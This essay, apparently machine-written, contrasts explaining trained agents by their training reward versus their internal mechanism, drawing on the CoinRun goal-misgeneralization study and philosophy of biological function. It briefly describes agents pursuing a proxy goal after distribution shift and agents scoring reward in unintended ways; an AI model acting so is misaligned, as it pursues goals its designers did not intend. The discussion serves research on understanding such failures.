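# Explaining Trained Agents: What They Were Selected For or How They Work

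## Two kinds of answer to why a trained agent acts as it does

In reinforcement learning, programmers let an agent act and score the results with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so programmers don't have to write out what the agent should do. The resulting agent can be very capable, but training produces a long list of numbers, so nobody can simply read the agent's code to see why it behaves as it does. Researchers explain such agents in two ways: by what the training rewarded, or by the computation inside the finished agent. How the two kinds of explanation relate is a question for AI safety, and it closely resembles a much older debate in biology about how to explain the parts and habits of organisms.

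The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is always at the far right, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The game software generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route. After training, the agent runs competently to the right.

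A teleological explanation of why the agent runs right is that doing so led to reward during training, and training strengthened whatever led to reward. A mechanistic explanation is that the agent's network computes certain features from the picture on the screen, and those features raise the probability of the action "move right". The two explanations are compatible, but the first does not identify the features and the second does not explain how the network came to compute them.

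### How training by reward works

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps what the agent observes to the probabilities of its possible actions. In CoinRun, a neural network takes the image on the screen as its observation and gives each action a probability (say 70% for moving right and 10% for jumping). The agent then picks its next action at random according to these probabilities. How the network turns images into probabilities depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its parts. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so is the agent's behaviour.

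An episode is one run through a level, from the start until the agent reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The reward function is the rule that scores what happens in it, here 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. After collecting a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the weights. The simplest rule for doing so is the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

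Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them. The step size $\alpha$ is a small number the engineers choose, $R$ is the reward that followed the action, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action $a$ it took on seeing $s$. For each weight, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ has an entry giving the rate at which the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight increases. The update shifts every weight in the direction that makes the action just taken more probable, and shifts it further when the reward is larger.

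The logarithm makes the update larger for actions the policy rarely takes, which offsets their being sampled less often. Averaged over many episodes, the updates then point towards higher expected reward, rather than towards the actions the agent already takes most often.

For example, suppose a policy has a single weight $w$ and two actions, left and right, with the probability of right equal to $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w = 0$, that probability is 50% and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. If the agent goes right and earns a reward of 10, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of going right rises to about 62%. A second reward of 10 for going right raises it to about 71%. If the agent had gone right and earned nothing, the weight would not have changed.

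Real episodes contain many actions and perhaps one reward at the end, so this rule reinforces a pointless hop on the way to the coin as much as the jump that cleared a pit. Useful actions gain more reinforcement than useless ones only over many episodes, because they occur more reliably in the episodes that end well.

To reduce this noise, many methods train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which estimates from the current observation how much reward is still to come. The algorithm then replaces $R$ in the update with the reward obtained minus the critic's estimate. If the critic estimated 8 and the episode earned a reward of 10, the multiplier is 2. If the episode earned nothing, the multiplier is −8 and the action becomes less likely, so failures now change the weights too. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common method of this type.

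In this basic setting, the policy never receives the reward. It takes the screen as input and outputs a set of probabilities. The reward is used only afterwards, to calculate changes to the weights. After training, the engineers can delete the scoring code and the agent will run to the right exactly as before. Comparing the agent to a dog working for a biscuit is therefore misleading if it implies that the agent must represent the reward.

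That point has limits. Some designs feed rewards or a target score into the network as input, and others plan ahead using predicted rewards. Even in the basic setting, the actor and critic often share part of a network, so features that help predict reward are available for choosing actions. The update rule also doesn't rule out a policy that represents its own reward and aims at it. But under that rule, such a policy is only one possible result of training, and the word "reward" alone is not evidence that training has produced it.

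### What "its purpose" can mean

People who say that the agent runs right "in order to get the coin" may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that the designers wanted an agent that collects coins, which would be true even if training had failed completely.

They may mean the reward function used in training, which in CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin. This is a fact about the process that shaped the weights. The reward function can depart from the designers' intention if they write it badly, as when an agent finds a way to score points that nobody wanted it to use. In CoinRun, the reward function matches the designers' intention.

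Or they may mean a goal that the agent itself represents, an internal state that stands for the coin and steers the agent's actions towards it. Whether the agent has such a state depends on how its network works, and can't be determined from the designers' wishes or the scoring rule. An agent could run right without representing any goal if its network made "move right" probable on nearly every screen.

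"Teleological" here refers to the training criterion. A teleological explanation of the agent, or of some part of it, cites what training selected it for. It is disputed whether "selected" is the right word for what a policy-gradient update does, but the explanation is about the history of the weights and does not attribute wishes to the agent.

Some writers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions intelligible to the people they affect, call an explanation teleological when it cites the agent's own goals. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) contrasts mechanistic explanations with teleological ones, such as "Mary opened the fridge in order to get some milk", and examines which kind people prefer for a self-driving car. Teleological explanations of this kind adopt the intentional stance, in which the speaker predicts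 and describes behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a kitchen that picks up an onion because it intends to put it in the pot later. In that paper, people attribute the intention to an agent whose behaviour is orderly enough to support the inference.

The vocabulary is no tidier in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets apart "telic" explanations, which cite a phenomenon's purpose, aims or function, and gives the heart's pumping of blood as an example. It requires explanations in the field to be causal and mechanistic. This clearly separates mechanistic explanations from telic ones, but it groups aims with function, and for a trained agent the two need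 separating. The function of running right depends on the agent's training history, while an aim, if the agent has one, is in the network now, and a mechanistic explanation might identify it.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists ran into the same problem. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August, and listed four causes that he considered equally legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it has not and stays put. Its physiology makes it ready to leave once the hours of daylight drop below a certain level. And a mass of cold air came through that day.

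Mayr called the short days, the bird's readiness and the cold air the proximate causes of the migration. He called the winter shortage of food and the genetic disposition the ultimate causes, which natural selection has built into the system over many thousands of generations. A full understanding needs both, and he thought many heated arguments in biology arose because one side was discussing proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. In his example, earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb countered with the discovery that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland can make their legs grow at any time, even in the youngest ones, which could not live on land. The experiment identifies what triggers the growth, but it does not explain why frogs have a developmental programme with such a trigger.

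The coin agent fits this pattern fairly well. The features that raise the probability of moving right are proximate causes, and the history of reward is the ultimate cause. Fifty years after Mayr gave his account, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues reported in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* that it was still widely accepted, but they also asked whether the dichotomy was still useful.

Mayr also complained that writers used "teleological" both for the way natural selection improves organisms over generations and for the goal-directed behaviour of an individual that runs on an inherited program. He wanted "teleonomic" for systems that run on a program, and held that an individual with such a program can act purposefully but a historical process cannot. A teleological explanation of a trained agent can respect that warning, because it need not suppose that training has a purpose. But unlike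 the warbler, a trained agent has engineers who wanted something and chose the reward function accordingly, so it is easy to confuse the training criterion with their intention.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after Mayr's article, the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the explanation of animal behaviour into four questions. The questions about mechanism and development concern Mayr's proximate causes, and those about function and evolutionary history concern his ultimate causes.

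| Question | Asked of an animal | An answer for the coin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What inside the animal produces the behaviour? | Features that the network computes from the screen raise the probability of moving right. |
| Development | How does the individual come to behave this way? | Repeated updates turned a random network into one that runs right. |
| Function | What does the behaviour contribute to survival and reproduction? | In the training levels, running right led to the coin and so to reward. |
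| Evolutionary history | Through what stages did the behaviour evolve? | Engineers took the network design and the training method over from earlier agents. |

Some papers fill in the table differently. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a science of machines modelled on the study of animals, puts learning from reward under development. Its example is a trading agent that learns odd short-term strategies from its own past actions and the market's response. It defines function as what a machine's behaviour does for the people and institutions that use it, and it describes the forces that make some machines more common than others as largely commercial. For example, developers copy a trading strategy that works, and buyers avoid a car that does not put its passengers first. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the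 questions similarly and puts the incentives that shaped the dominant models under evolution.

Their placement is reasonable, and it shows a difference between animals and trained agents that the analogy between them obscures. A warbler species acquires its dispositions through selection over generations, and each bird then develops and learns within its lifetime. For the coin agent, training fills both roles. The updates through which the agent develops are also the only part of its history that favoured running right because of what running right achieved. Anyone who puts reward in the row for function is therefore treating training as something like natural selection, and that step needs an argument. Philosophers of biology also disagree about whether a trait's function depends on its history at all.

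### Why the choice matters in new situations

Both explanations predict that the agent will run right in levels like those it trained on, so the choice between them matters mainly under a distribution shift, when the agent meets situations unlike those of its training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent after such a shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a loss of ability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

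In the CoinRun training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going to the end were the same thing. Reaching the end was a proxy, meaning that it coincided with reward in training but does not always do so elsewhere. Suppose the coin is moved to the middle of the level. Someone who explains the agent by its reward function will predict that it goes to the coin. That prediction will mostly be wrong, because the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues generally ignored the moved coin and continued to the end. The reward function specified exactly what the designers wanted, so it was not at fault.

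A more careful teleological explanation would cite everything that went with reward in training. That would include running right, but also the coin and the wall beside it, and the reward history alone does not rank them. A mechanistic explanation could in principle do better by identifying the features that drive the actor and checking whether they are present in the new level. But the main analysis by Langosco and colleagues traced which parts of the screen affected the critic's estimate of future reward, not which features affected the actor. Features can also respond to unfamiliar screens in ways that no one observed during training.

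Mayr thought biologists could accept a gap of this kind. He wrote that the theory of natural selection describes and explains with considerable precision but cannot make reliable predictions, and he concluded from this that explanation and prediction are separate achievements. An engineer deciding whether to release an agent can accept the gap less easily, because the behaviour that matters has not happened yet. An agent that loses its abilities in a new setting can cause accidents, but an agent that keeps them and pursues the wrong goal can, as Langosco and colleagues point out, use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

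## What philosophers of biology mean by a function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function and the noise is a side effect, but it is hard to say why. The parts of a trained network also have many effects, so the same difficulty arises for them.

According to Garson's *Function and Teleology*, function statements have two properties that need explaining. First, they seem to explain why a trait exists. Saying that the kidney's function is to extract waste from the blood roughly says why animals have kidneys. But a kidney has to exist before it can extract anything, so the effect seems to come too late to explain the organ. Second, function statements set a standard. A kidney that no longer filters blood is failing at something, but a kidney that never forms stones is not. A camera's standard comes from its manufacturer, but a kidney has no manufacturer. The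 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) adds a third test that most theorists accept, that a theory should distinguish a trait's functions from its accidental uses, such as the nose's use in holding up glasses.

### A part is there because of what it does

The modern debate starts from an article that the philosopher Larry Wright published in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when two conditions hold:

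1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

On Wright's view, the heart's function is to pump blood, since animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping results from the heart's being there. Hearts also make noise, but that isn't why animals have them, so making noise isn't their function. Windscreen wipers have the function of clearing water, since manufacturers fit them because they do that. Even Amundson and Lauder, who defend a rival theory, find it intuitively pleasing that on Wright's view a trait's function helps to explain how the trait came to exist.

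Wright wanted one analysis for both organisms and artifacts, but his was broad enough to include effects that are not functions. Garson retells a counterexample by the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping chemical knocks out any scientist who comes to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, and knocking them out is a consequence of the leak. Both of Wright's conditions hold, yet nobody would call this the leak's function. Likewise, obesity can persist because it makes a person sedentary, but it isn't there to serve that function.

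Critics also found Wright's use of "because" puzzling. He denied that "X is there because it does Z" means that things like X did Z in the past. His critics could not see what else it might mean, or how a fact about what hearts do now could cause hearts to be here now.

### Functions as selected effects

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, answers with an openly historical definition. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items (or a copy of a copy), those items did F partly because of the properties it copied from them, and it exists because they did F. An item can also derive a function from whatever produced it. For example, an antibody that no ancestor ever had still has a function, because the immune system that made it has the function of fighting infection by making antibodies.

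Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, ties function more closely to natural selection. In the passage Buller quotes, a part's proper function is to do what parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. This is usually called a selected-effect function, meaning the past effect of a trait that explains why the trait persisted or multiplied. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject the theory but call it the most widely accepted of the historical accounts.

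On this theory, the heart's function is to pump because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, who inherited the genes for such hearts. The heart's noise is not a function, because it made no difference to how many offspring anyone left. The pumping that explains today's hearts took place in earlier animals, so the effect comes before what it explains. Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which exist today because stripes deterred biting flies in the past. Boorse's leak has no function, since it was never selected over another leak that was worse at knocking people out.

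Theorists disagree about how much competition a function requires. Suppose a gene that does nothing useful spreads through a small population by luck, and then the environment changes so that no animal without the gene could survive. The gene's effect now helps explain why the gene persists, but the gene never beat a rival by having that effect. On what Buller calls the strong theory, the gene has no function, while on the weak theory it has one because it contributes to reproduction. This matters for trained agents because ordinary reward training adjusts a single network rather than picking the best of a population.

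### How a part can fail at its function

Millikan appeals to history mainly to account for malfunction. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping, because its function comes from what earlier hearts did. If its function were whatever it can do now, a heart that can't pump would not have that function, so its failure to pump would not be a malfunction.

Millikan argues that resemblance to working hearts can't explain why a diseased heart counts as a heart, because resemblance is neither enough nor necessary for belonging to a type. A piece of driftwood shaped like an oar isn't an oar, and a can opener built on a new principle is a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one and doesn't work. What most parts of a type do can't explain it either, since most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate.

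Millikan also uses history to decide which failures count against a behaviour. A mouse can't run from cats underwater or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, but nobody would blame its escape behaviour for that. The behaviour only has to work in normal conditions, which Millikan proposes are, at the least, something like those in which it helped earlier mice survive. "Normal" can't mean average, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space.

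Two objections concern the definition itself. The philosopher Paul Davies argues that if "heart" means "thing with the function of pumping", then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart, and so can't be a malfunctioning one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies by adding a condition about structure to what makes something a heart. The other objection is that William Harvey identified the function of the heart in 1628 without any theory of natural selection, so he can't have meant what Millikan and Neander mean. Millikan accepts this. She compares her definition to "water is H₂O", which describes what water is rather than what people had in mind when they used the word. Neander instead defends the theory as an analysis of modern biologists' concept of function, not Harvey's.

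### Functions as causal roles

Cummins (1975) argues in *Functional Analysis* that the accounts above start from the wrong question. He thinks a part's function explains how a system does something, not why the part is there.

One of his arguments is that we can't infer from an effect which part produces it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* explains that Ernest Nagel, an earlier theorist, took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that organisms with a circulatory system pump blood only if they have a heart. But surgeons can replace a heart with an artificial pump. And a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste even though the right one could normally remove it alone.

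Cummins also argues against using natural selection to explain a part's presence by what it does. Whether an organism has a part depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and mutations alter plans regardless of what the change will do. Selection can remove organisms with bad plans, but it can't change a plan. His example is the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is losing water. He thinks the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both, so what it does can't explain why it's there.

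McClamrock replies in *Functional Analysis and Etiology* that what a structure does can help to explain its presence even in an evolved organism. Cummins is right that no heart was created by its own pumping, but Millikan and Neander need to claim only that pumping in earlier animals explains why genetic plans for hearts are still around to inherit. Cummins nearly grants this when he allows that selection can explain why a sort of organism with vacuoles occurs. The marine case doesn't settle the question, because if those species inherited the vacuole from freshwater ancestors, selection for removing water could explain its presence in both. Philosophers still disagree about whether selection merely filters variations that arise independently, as the philosopher Elliott Sober holds, or also helps to create traits, as Neander holds.

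Cummins's positive theory doesn't depend on winning that dispute. He compares a functional explanation to an account of an assembly line, which can turn out a product because each worker does a simpler task and the tasks are organised in the right way. His definition generalises this. A part $x$ has the function of doing $F$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to do $G$, if and only if:

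1. $x$ is capable of doing $F$ in $s$; and
2. $A$ adequately explains how $s$ can do $G$, partly by citing $x$'s capacity to do $F$.

The heart has the causal-role function of pumping, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. We can then explain how the heart pumps by describing its chambers and valves. This kind of explanation doesn't cover where hearts came from, so an anatomist can give it without knowing any evolutionary history.

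Since Cummins and the selected-effects theorists are explaining different things, some philosophers accept both kinds of function. But the theories conflict over malfunction. Cummins's first condition requires that the part can do $F$. A heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood therefore lacks the function, and Cummins doesn't think a theory of function has to avoid this result. More recently, Brandon Conley has tried to account for malfunction without appealing to history, by comparing a part with similar parts in similar systems. On this account, the damaged heart malfunctions because it doesn't play the role that other hearts play in other bodies.

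### Are causal roles too easy to come by?

A part's causal role also depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. Cummins accepts that if a psychologist explained some mental disposition by the sound of a person's heartbeat, the psychologist could properly say that the heart functions as a noise-maker. Rubner (2023), in *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, thinks this makes functions look more subjective than they are. Researchers choose which capacity to explain, but they don't choose whether a system has it or how the system's parts contribute to it.

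Even so, causal roles seem to be much more common than functions. Dong and Piccinini point out in *Rethinking Biological Functions* that neurons transmit signals and also produce heat. Both are causal roles, but only transmitting signals seems to be a function of neurons. Millikan gives the example of clouds, which have a role in the water cycle that keeps soil moist but don't seem to be *for* anything. We can even analyse how a part of the body contributes to disease or death.

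Cummins anticipated the problem with an example. Each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and together these sounds make up a general circulatory noise. The noise can vary in tempo because the heart can beat at different rates, so throbbing appears to be a function of the heart. Cummins answers that this analysis explains very little, because it breaks a noise down into smaller noises. An analysis explains more when the capacities of the parts are much simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and when it takes a complex organisation of the parts to produce that capacity. Explaining how a machine solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros would meet these conditions well. Whether it is appropriate to talk of functions is therefore a matter of degree, which Cummins admits may be "philosophically disappointing".

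His answer excludes the circulatory noise, but not every unwanted function. A good explanation of how a tumour grows, for example, may involve very simple parts and very complex organisation. This is a problem for someone who wants to know what a part is *for*, but someone who wants to know how a system works can accept that a part has a role in a disease. Millikan concludes that Cummins has defined what it is to *function as* something, as a rock functions as a paperweight, and not what it is to have a function.

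### Accidental duplicates and changes of use

The selected-effects theory has the opposite difficulty, since it implies that some things that seem to have functions have none. In an extreme example from Millikan herself, scattered molecules come together by cosmic accident and form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart pumps blood as the original's does. But it isn't a copy of any earlier heart, and nothing with a function produced it, so on this theory pumping isn't its function. Philosophers usually call such a creature Swampman, after Donald Davidson's story in which lightning strikes a swamp and assembles a replica of him. On Cummins's theory, Swampman's heart has the same function as anyone else's, and many people find that obviously correct.

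On Millikan's view, complex organisation is a reliable sign that a part has a function, because in the actual world nothing as complex as a person has ever arisen by accident, but present organisation is not what gives the part its function. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which has fooled people who knew what "gold" meant. Similarly, turning litmus paper red is a reliable sign that something is an acid, but it is not what makes it one.

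The reply is coherent, but it assumes that a single underlying thing explains why people talk of functions, just as H₂O explains why they talk of water. Millikan herself mentions jade, which turned out to be two chemically different minerals. Someone who thinks "function" also covers two different things can accept everything she says about history and still hold that Swampman's heart has a function in the other sense.

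A more ordinary problem is that traits change use. Feathers may have first spread because they helped in mating displays, then helped keep animals warm, and later helped them fly. A blind cave fish, *Phreatichthys andruzzii*, has a rudimentary eye that doesn't work but isn't defective either. Its ancestors' eyes persisted because they provided sight, so a theory that counted all past selection would have to call the rudimentary eye defective.

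The standard fix is to count only recent selection. The philosopher Paul Griffiths defines "recent" as a period long enough, given the mutation rate and population size, for the trait to have begun to shrink or disappear if it had contributed nothing. Flight then becomes a function of feathers once selection for flying maintains them, and the fish's eye has lost its function. Some critics still find the boundary too vague to test. The fix also leaves a new trait without a selected-effect function until selection has had time to act, even if the trait is useful immediately, as when a mutation lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar.

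### Functions as contributions to goals

Justin Garson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini have defended another view, that a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. These goals are biological and need not be in anyone's mind. Dong and Piccinini list survival, development, reproduction and helping others. The bacterium's new trait has a function from the start because it contributes to survival now. Clouds have no function because the water cycle is not an organism with goals. Dong and Piccinini also treat the heat from neurons as incidental, although this seems less certain for an animal that needs to stay warm.

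The contribution has to be regular. Suppose someone with a headache goes out for painkillers, and a bomb destroys their office while they are away. The headache saved their life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. A part malfunctions when it fails to make its contribution at the appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so the theory allows for malfunction without reference to how the part evolved.

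In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini describes a fault he later found in this account, using an example from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. A stomach may contain food without digesting it because its owner is exercising hard, which is healthy, or because a poison has paralysed it. In both cases the stomach contributes nothing to its owner's goals, so the account doesn't distinguish them. Piccinini's solution is to consider trade-offs between functions that draw on the same limited resources. During exercise, the body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, pausing digestion for a more urgent function. Poison involves no such trade-off, so the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning.

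Rubner argues that the account still fails to separate functions from accidents. He proposes instead that a part's function is a *typical* way that parts of its type contribute to some capacity of the system in given circumstances. For example, polar bear fur has the function of reducing heat loss in the Arctic but not in the tropics.

### A network unit that responds to the coin

A unit is a small part of a neural network that combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. Suppose an agent trained on CoinRun has a unit in its actor whose output rises whenever a coin is on the screen, and a high output makes the agent more likely to move right. What is the unit's function?

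On the selected-effects theory, the unit's function depends on its training. The theory applies only if training by reward counts as a kind of selection, and Garson has extended it to some kinds of learning. In the training levels, moving right with the coin in view led to reward, so the updates strengthened the connection from the unit to that action. Raising the probability of moving right when a coin appears is then a selected effect of the unit. If the unit also made jumping slightly more likely, and this never affected the reward, the extra jumping would be a side effect, like the noise the heart makes.

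If a corrupted file sets the unit's incoming weights to zero, the unit no longer responds to coins. It still has its function but fails to perform it. If we instead move the coin to the middle of a level, the unit responds as before and the agent runs past the coin. Whether this is a failure depends on how we describe the unit's function. The unit succeeds if its function is to make the agent move right when a coin appears, but fails if its function is to bring the agent to the coin. Both descriptions fit the training history. Even under the second description, Millikan could say that the unit isn't defective, because its effects earned reward under different conditions.

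A causal-role explanation starts by choosing a capacity to explain. If the capacity is finishing the training levels, the unit may function as a trigger for the last run to the right. Researchers could check this by switching the unit off and seeing whether the agent still finishes. The same unit may also have a role in the agent's tendency to overshoot a moved coin, and Cummins's definition treats the two roles alike. This permissiveness is useful to someone investigating a failure. The corrupted unit has neither role. To call it broken on Conley's approach, researchers would compare it with the same unit in undamaged copies of the network.

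To apply the goal-contribution account, one has to decide whose goals count. Piccinini intends the account to cover artifacts as well as organisms, and for artifacts the natural candidates are the goals of their makers or users. The coin agent's designers want it to collect coins, and in the training levels the unit regularly helps it do so. If the designers' goals count, then helping to collect coins is the unit's function, and the unit doesn't make that contribution in levels where it drives the agent past the coin. The unit's function would instead depend on the agent's own goal if that were the one that counted. In a case of goal misgeneralization, researchers are still trying to find out what the agent's goal is, so they can't use the account to settle it.

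### Two networks with identical weights

The networks' version of Swampman is easy to state. One network gets its weights from training on CoinRun. Another gets its weights from a random number generator, which by an enormous coincidence produces exactly the same numbers. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights and the network design is the same, then

$$\theta_1 = \theta_2 \quad\text{implies}\quad \pi_{\theta_1}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\theta_2}(a \mid s) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every screen } s.$$

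On any given screen, the two networks assign the same probability to each action, even if neither has received that screen before. Each has a unit that responds to the coin, and the two units have the same causal roles. If the same designers adopt both networks to collect coins, the units also make the same contribution to the designers' goals. But only the trained network's unit has a selected-effect function.

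The coincidence won't happen in practice. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, the chance of generating one particular set at random is $2^{-16{,}000{,}000}$, or less than one in $10^{4{,}800{,}000}$. Networks with identical weights are common because engineers copy files, but Millikan's account can handle these copies. A copy of a trained network exists because of what the original's weights achieved, so its parts inherit the original's functions.

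The example shows that a network's history adds nothing to prediction once the weights are known. Anyone who could work out what these weights do on a new screen would predict both networks' behavior correctly without knowing which was trained. History can still help someone who can't work that out, because it is evidence about what the weights are likely to do. If the coin was always at the right in training, there is good reason to suspect that the agent will run past a coin in the middle. That suspicion would be just as correct about the random network, even though it has no training history.

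History can still explain why a network has a particular connection. The same account of the computation explains why either agent moved right on a particular screen, but the explanation for why the network contains a connection from a coin-responsive unit to "move right" differs between the two. The trained network has the connection because it led to reward, while the other has it by chance.

Cummins, who rejects the historical theory, describes a case with the same structure. A fragment of a ruined building falls onto a mosaic and happens to land where a sundial's pointer would stand. Local people tell the time by it for centuries. It casts the same shadow as a pointer placed there on purpose, but it isn't there because it casts a shadow. Cummins is still willing to say that its function is to tell the time, since standard use can give a thing a function. So one can accept that the two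 networks' origins have different explanations and still deny that a part's function depends on its origin.

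## The case for explaining agents by what they were trained to do

The case for teleological explanation starts from the fact that nobody can yet work out in full what a large network's weights do, whereas people wrote the training procedure and can usually describe it briefly. For someone who could work out what the weights do, the training history would add nothing. Supporters also argue that the training task limits what can be inside the network, and that knowing the task helps researchers predict mistakes they would not otherwise have looked for.

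### Short training code and long lists of weights

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Engineers understand this code, teach it and adapt it to build other systems. But the trained network consists of millions of weights. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that researchers can inspect every weight and calculate every step, and still can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

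Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to how little such networks can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go at a high level, and any short list leaves out a lot that would improve play. They expect capable networks to be more like Go, because most of the information in the weights comes from a complicated world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and neither fact follows from a general principle. A system with human-like knowledge of objects has to store many facts like these. When Lillicrap and Kording were writing, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even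 the compressed versions.

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. For a trained agent, the equivalent would be to study its training. But the training code alone explains little about any particular agent, since the same code would presumably have produced an agent that runs left if the coin had always been on the left. The coin agent's distinctive behaviour came from its training levels, and they count training data among the things that nobody can usefully summarise. That seems too pessimistic for CoinRun, where "the coin is always at the far right" is a short and exact description of the regularity that caused the problem.

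They also allow that someone may eventually find a language that describes trained networks compactly. They set a high standard for it, which is that programmers should be able to use it to write a powerful network without training one. Their argument is therefore partly about what researchers could do in 2019, and it would lose much of its force if such a language were found.

### Hard tasks leave fewer possible mechanisms

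A task can also explain a mechanism when few other mechanisms could have done the job. Fins evolved separately in several animal lineages, and the demands of swimming explain why they look alike. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, apply this reasoning to neural networks and brains. In their view, one way to understand a system is to know what it had to do and how few ways there were to do it.

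They call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the sets of systems that can do each task, then

$$S_A \subseteq S_B.$$

A harder task never has more solutions than an easier one, and usually has fewer. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle. Many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Two systems that both sort the photographs correctly are therefore more likely to resemble each other internally than two that can both tell the shapes apart.

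Cao and Yamins draw their evidence from vision. Researchers trained networks only to label photographs, then used the networks' internal activity to predict how neurons in monkeys' visual areas respond to images. The predictions were at least as good as those of models fitted directly to brain recordings, even though the networks' training had used no such recordings. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched with the wrong brain area all did worse. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be close to miraculous if the networks and the brain did not share important features. They explain the shared features by the task, arguing that a visual area responds as it does because recognising objects requires it.

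Some of the resemblance could come from the architecture, since the design of these networks drew on what was already known about the visual system. But the failure of untrained networks suggests that architecture isn't enough. Cao and Yamins treat architecture as a constraint, along with the task. They also accept that the method fails when a task is easy or when the outcome was an accident of history, because then there may be no reason why the system has one mechanism instead of another.

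The principle has mixed results for the coin agent. A policy that can collect the coin anywhere can collect it at the far right, but a policy that always runs right can collect it only there. CoinRun training always put the coin at the far right, so an agent could succeed without ever using the coin's position. Pits and enemies, however, change position from level to level, so an agent that finishes reliably almost has to respond to them. The training task is therefore a much better explanation of why the network has some way of detecting pits than of anything the network does about coins.

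### Predicting a language model's mistakes

The clearest attempt to test teleological explanation concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model continues a piece of text. Most of its training consists of predicting the next word in text from the Internet, although people use it for translation, arithmetic, programming and much else. In *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is the technical name for next-word prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed working out from this training which questions a model would get wrong. They call this method the teleological approach.

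They compare it to a prediction about birds. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds each year and finds them months later. Its relative the scrub jay depends much less on stored seeds. A biologist who knew only this, and nothing about the birds' brains, would expect the nutcracker to have the better spatial memory, and in experiments it does.

For a trained network, McCoy and colleagues consider three factors:

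1. the training task, which for a language model is next-word prediction;
2. the training distribution, meaning which examples the network meets and how often, which here is Internet text; and
3. the architecture, which here is a neural network of the kind called a transformer.

From these they predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less.

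The prediction about answers rests on Bayes' rule. A model trained on next-word prediction has to find a probable output given its input, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \, P(\text{output}).$$

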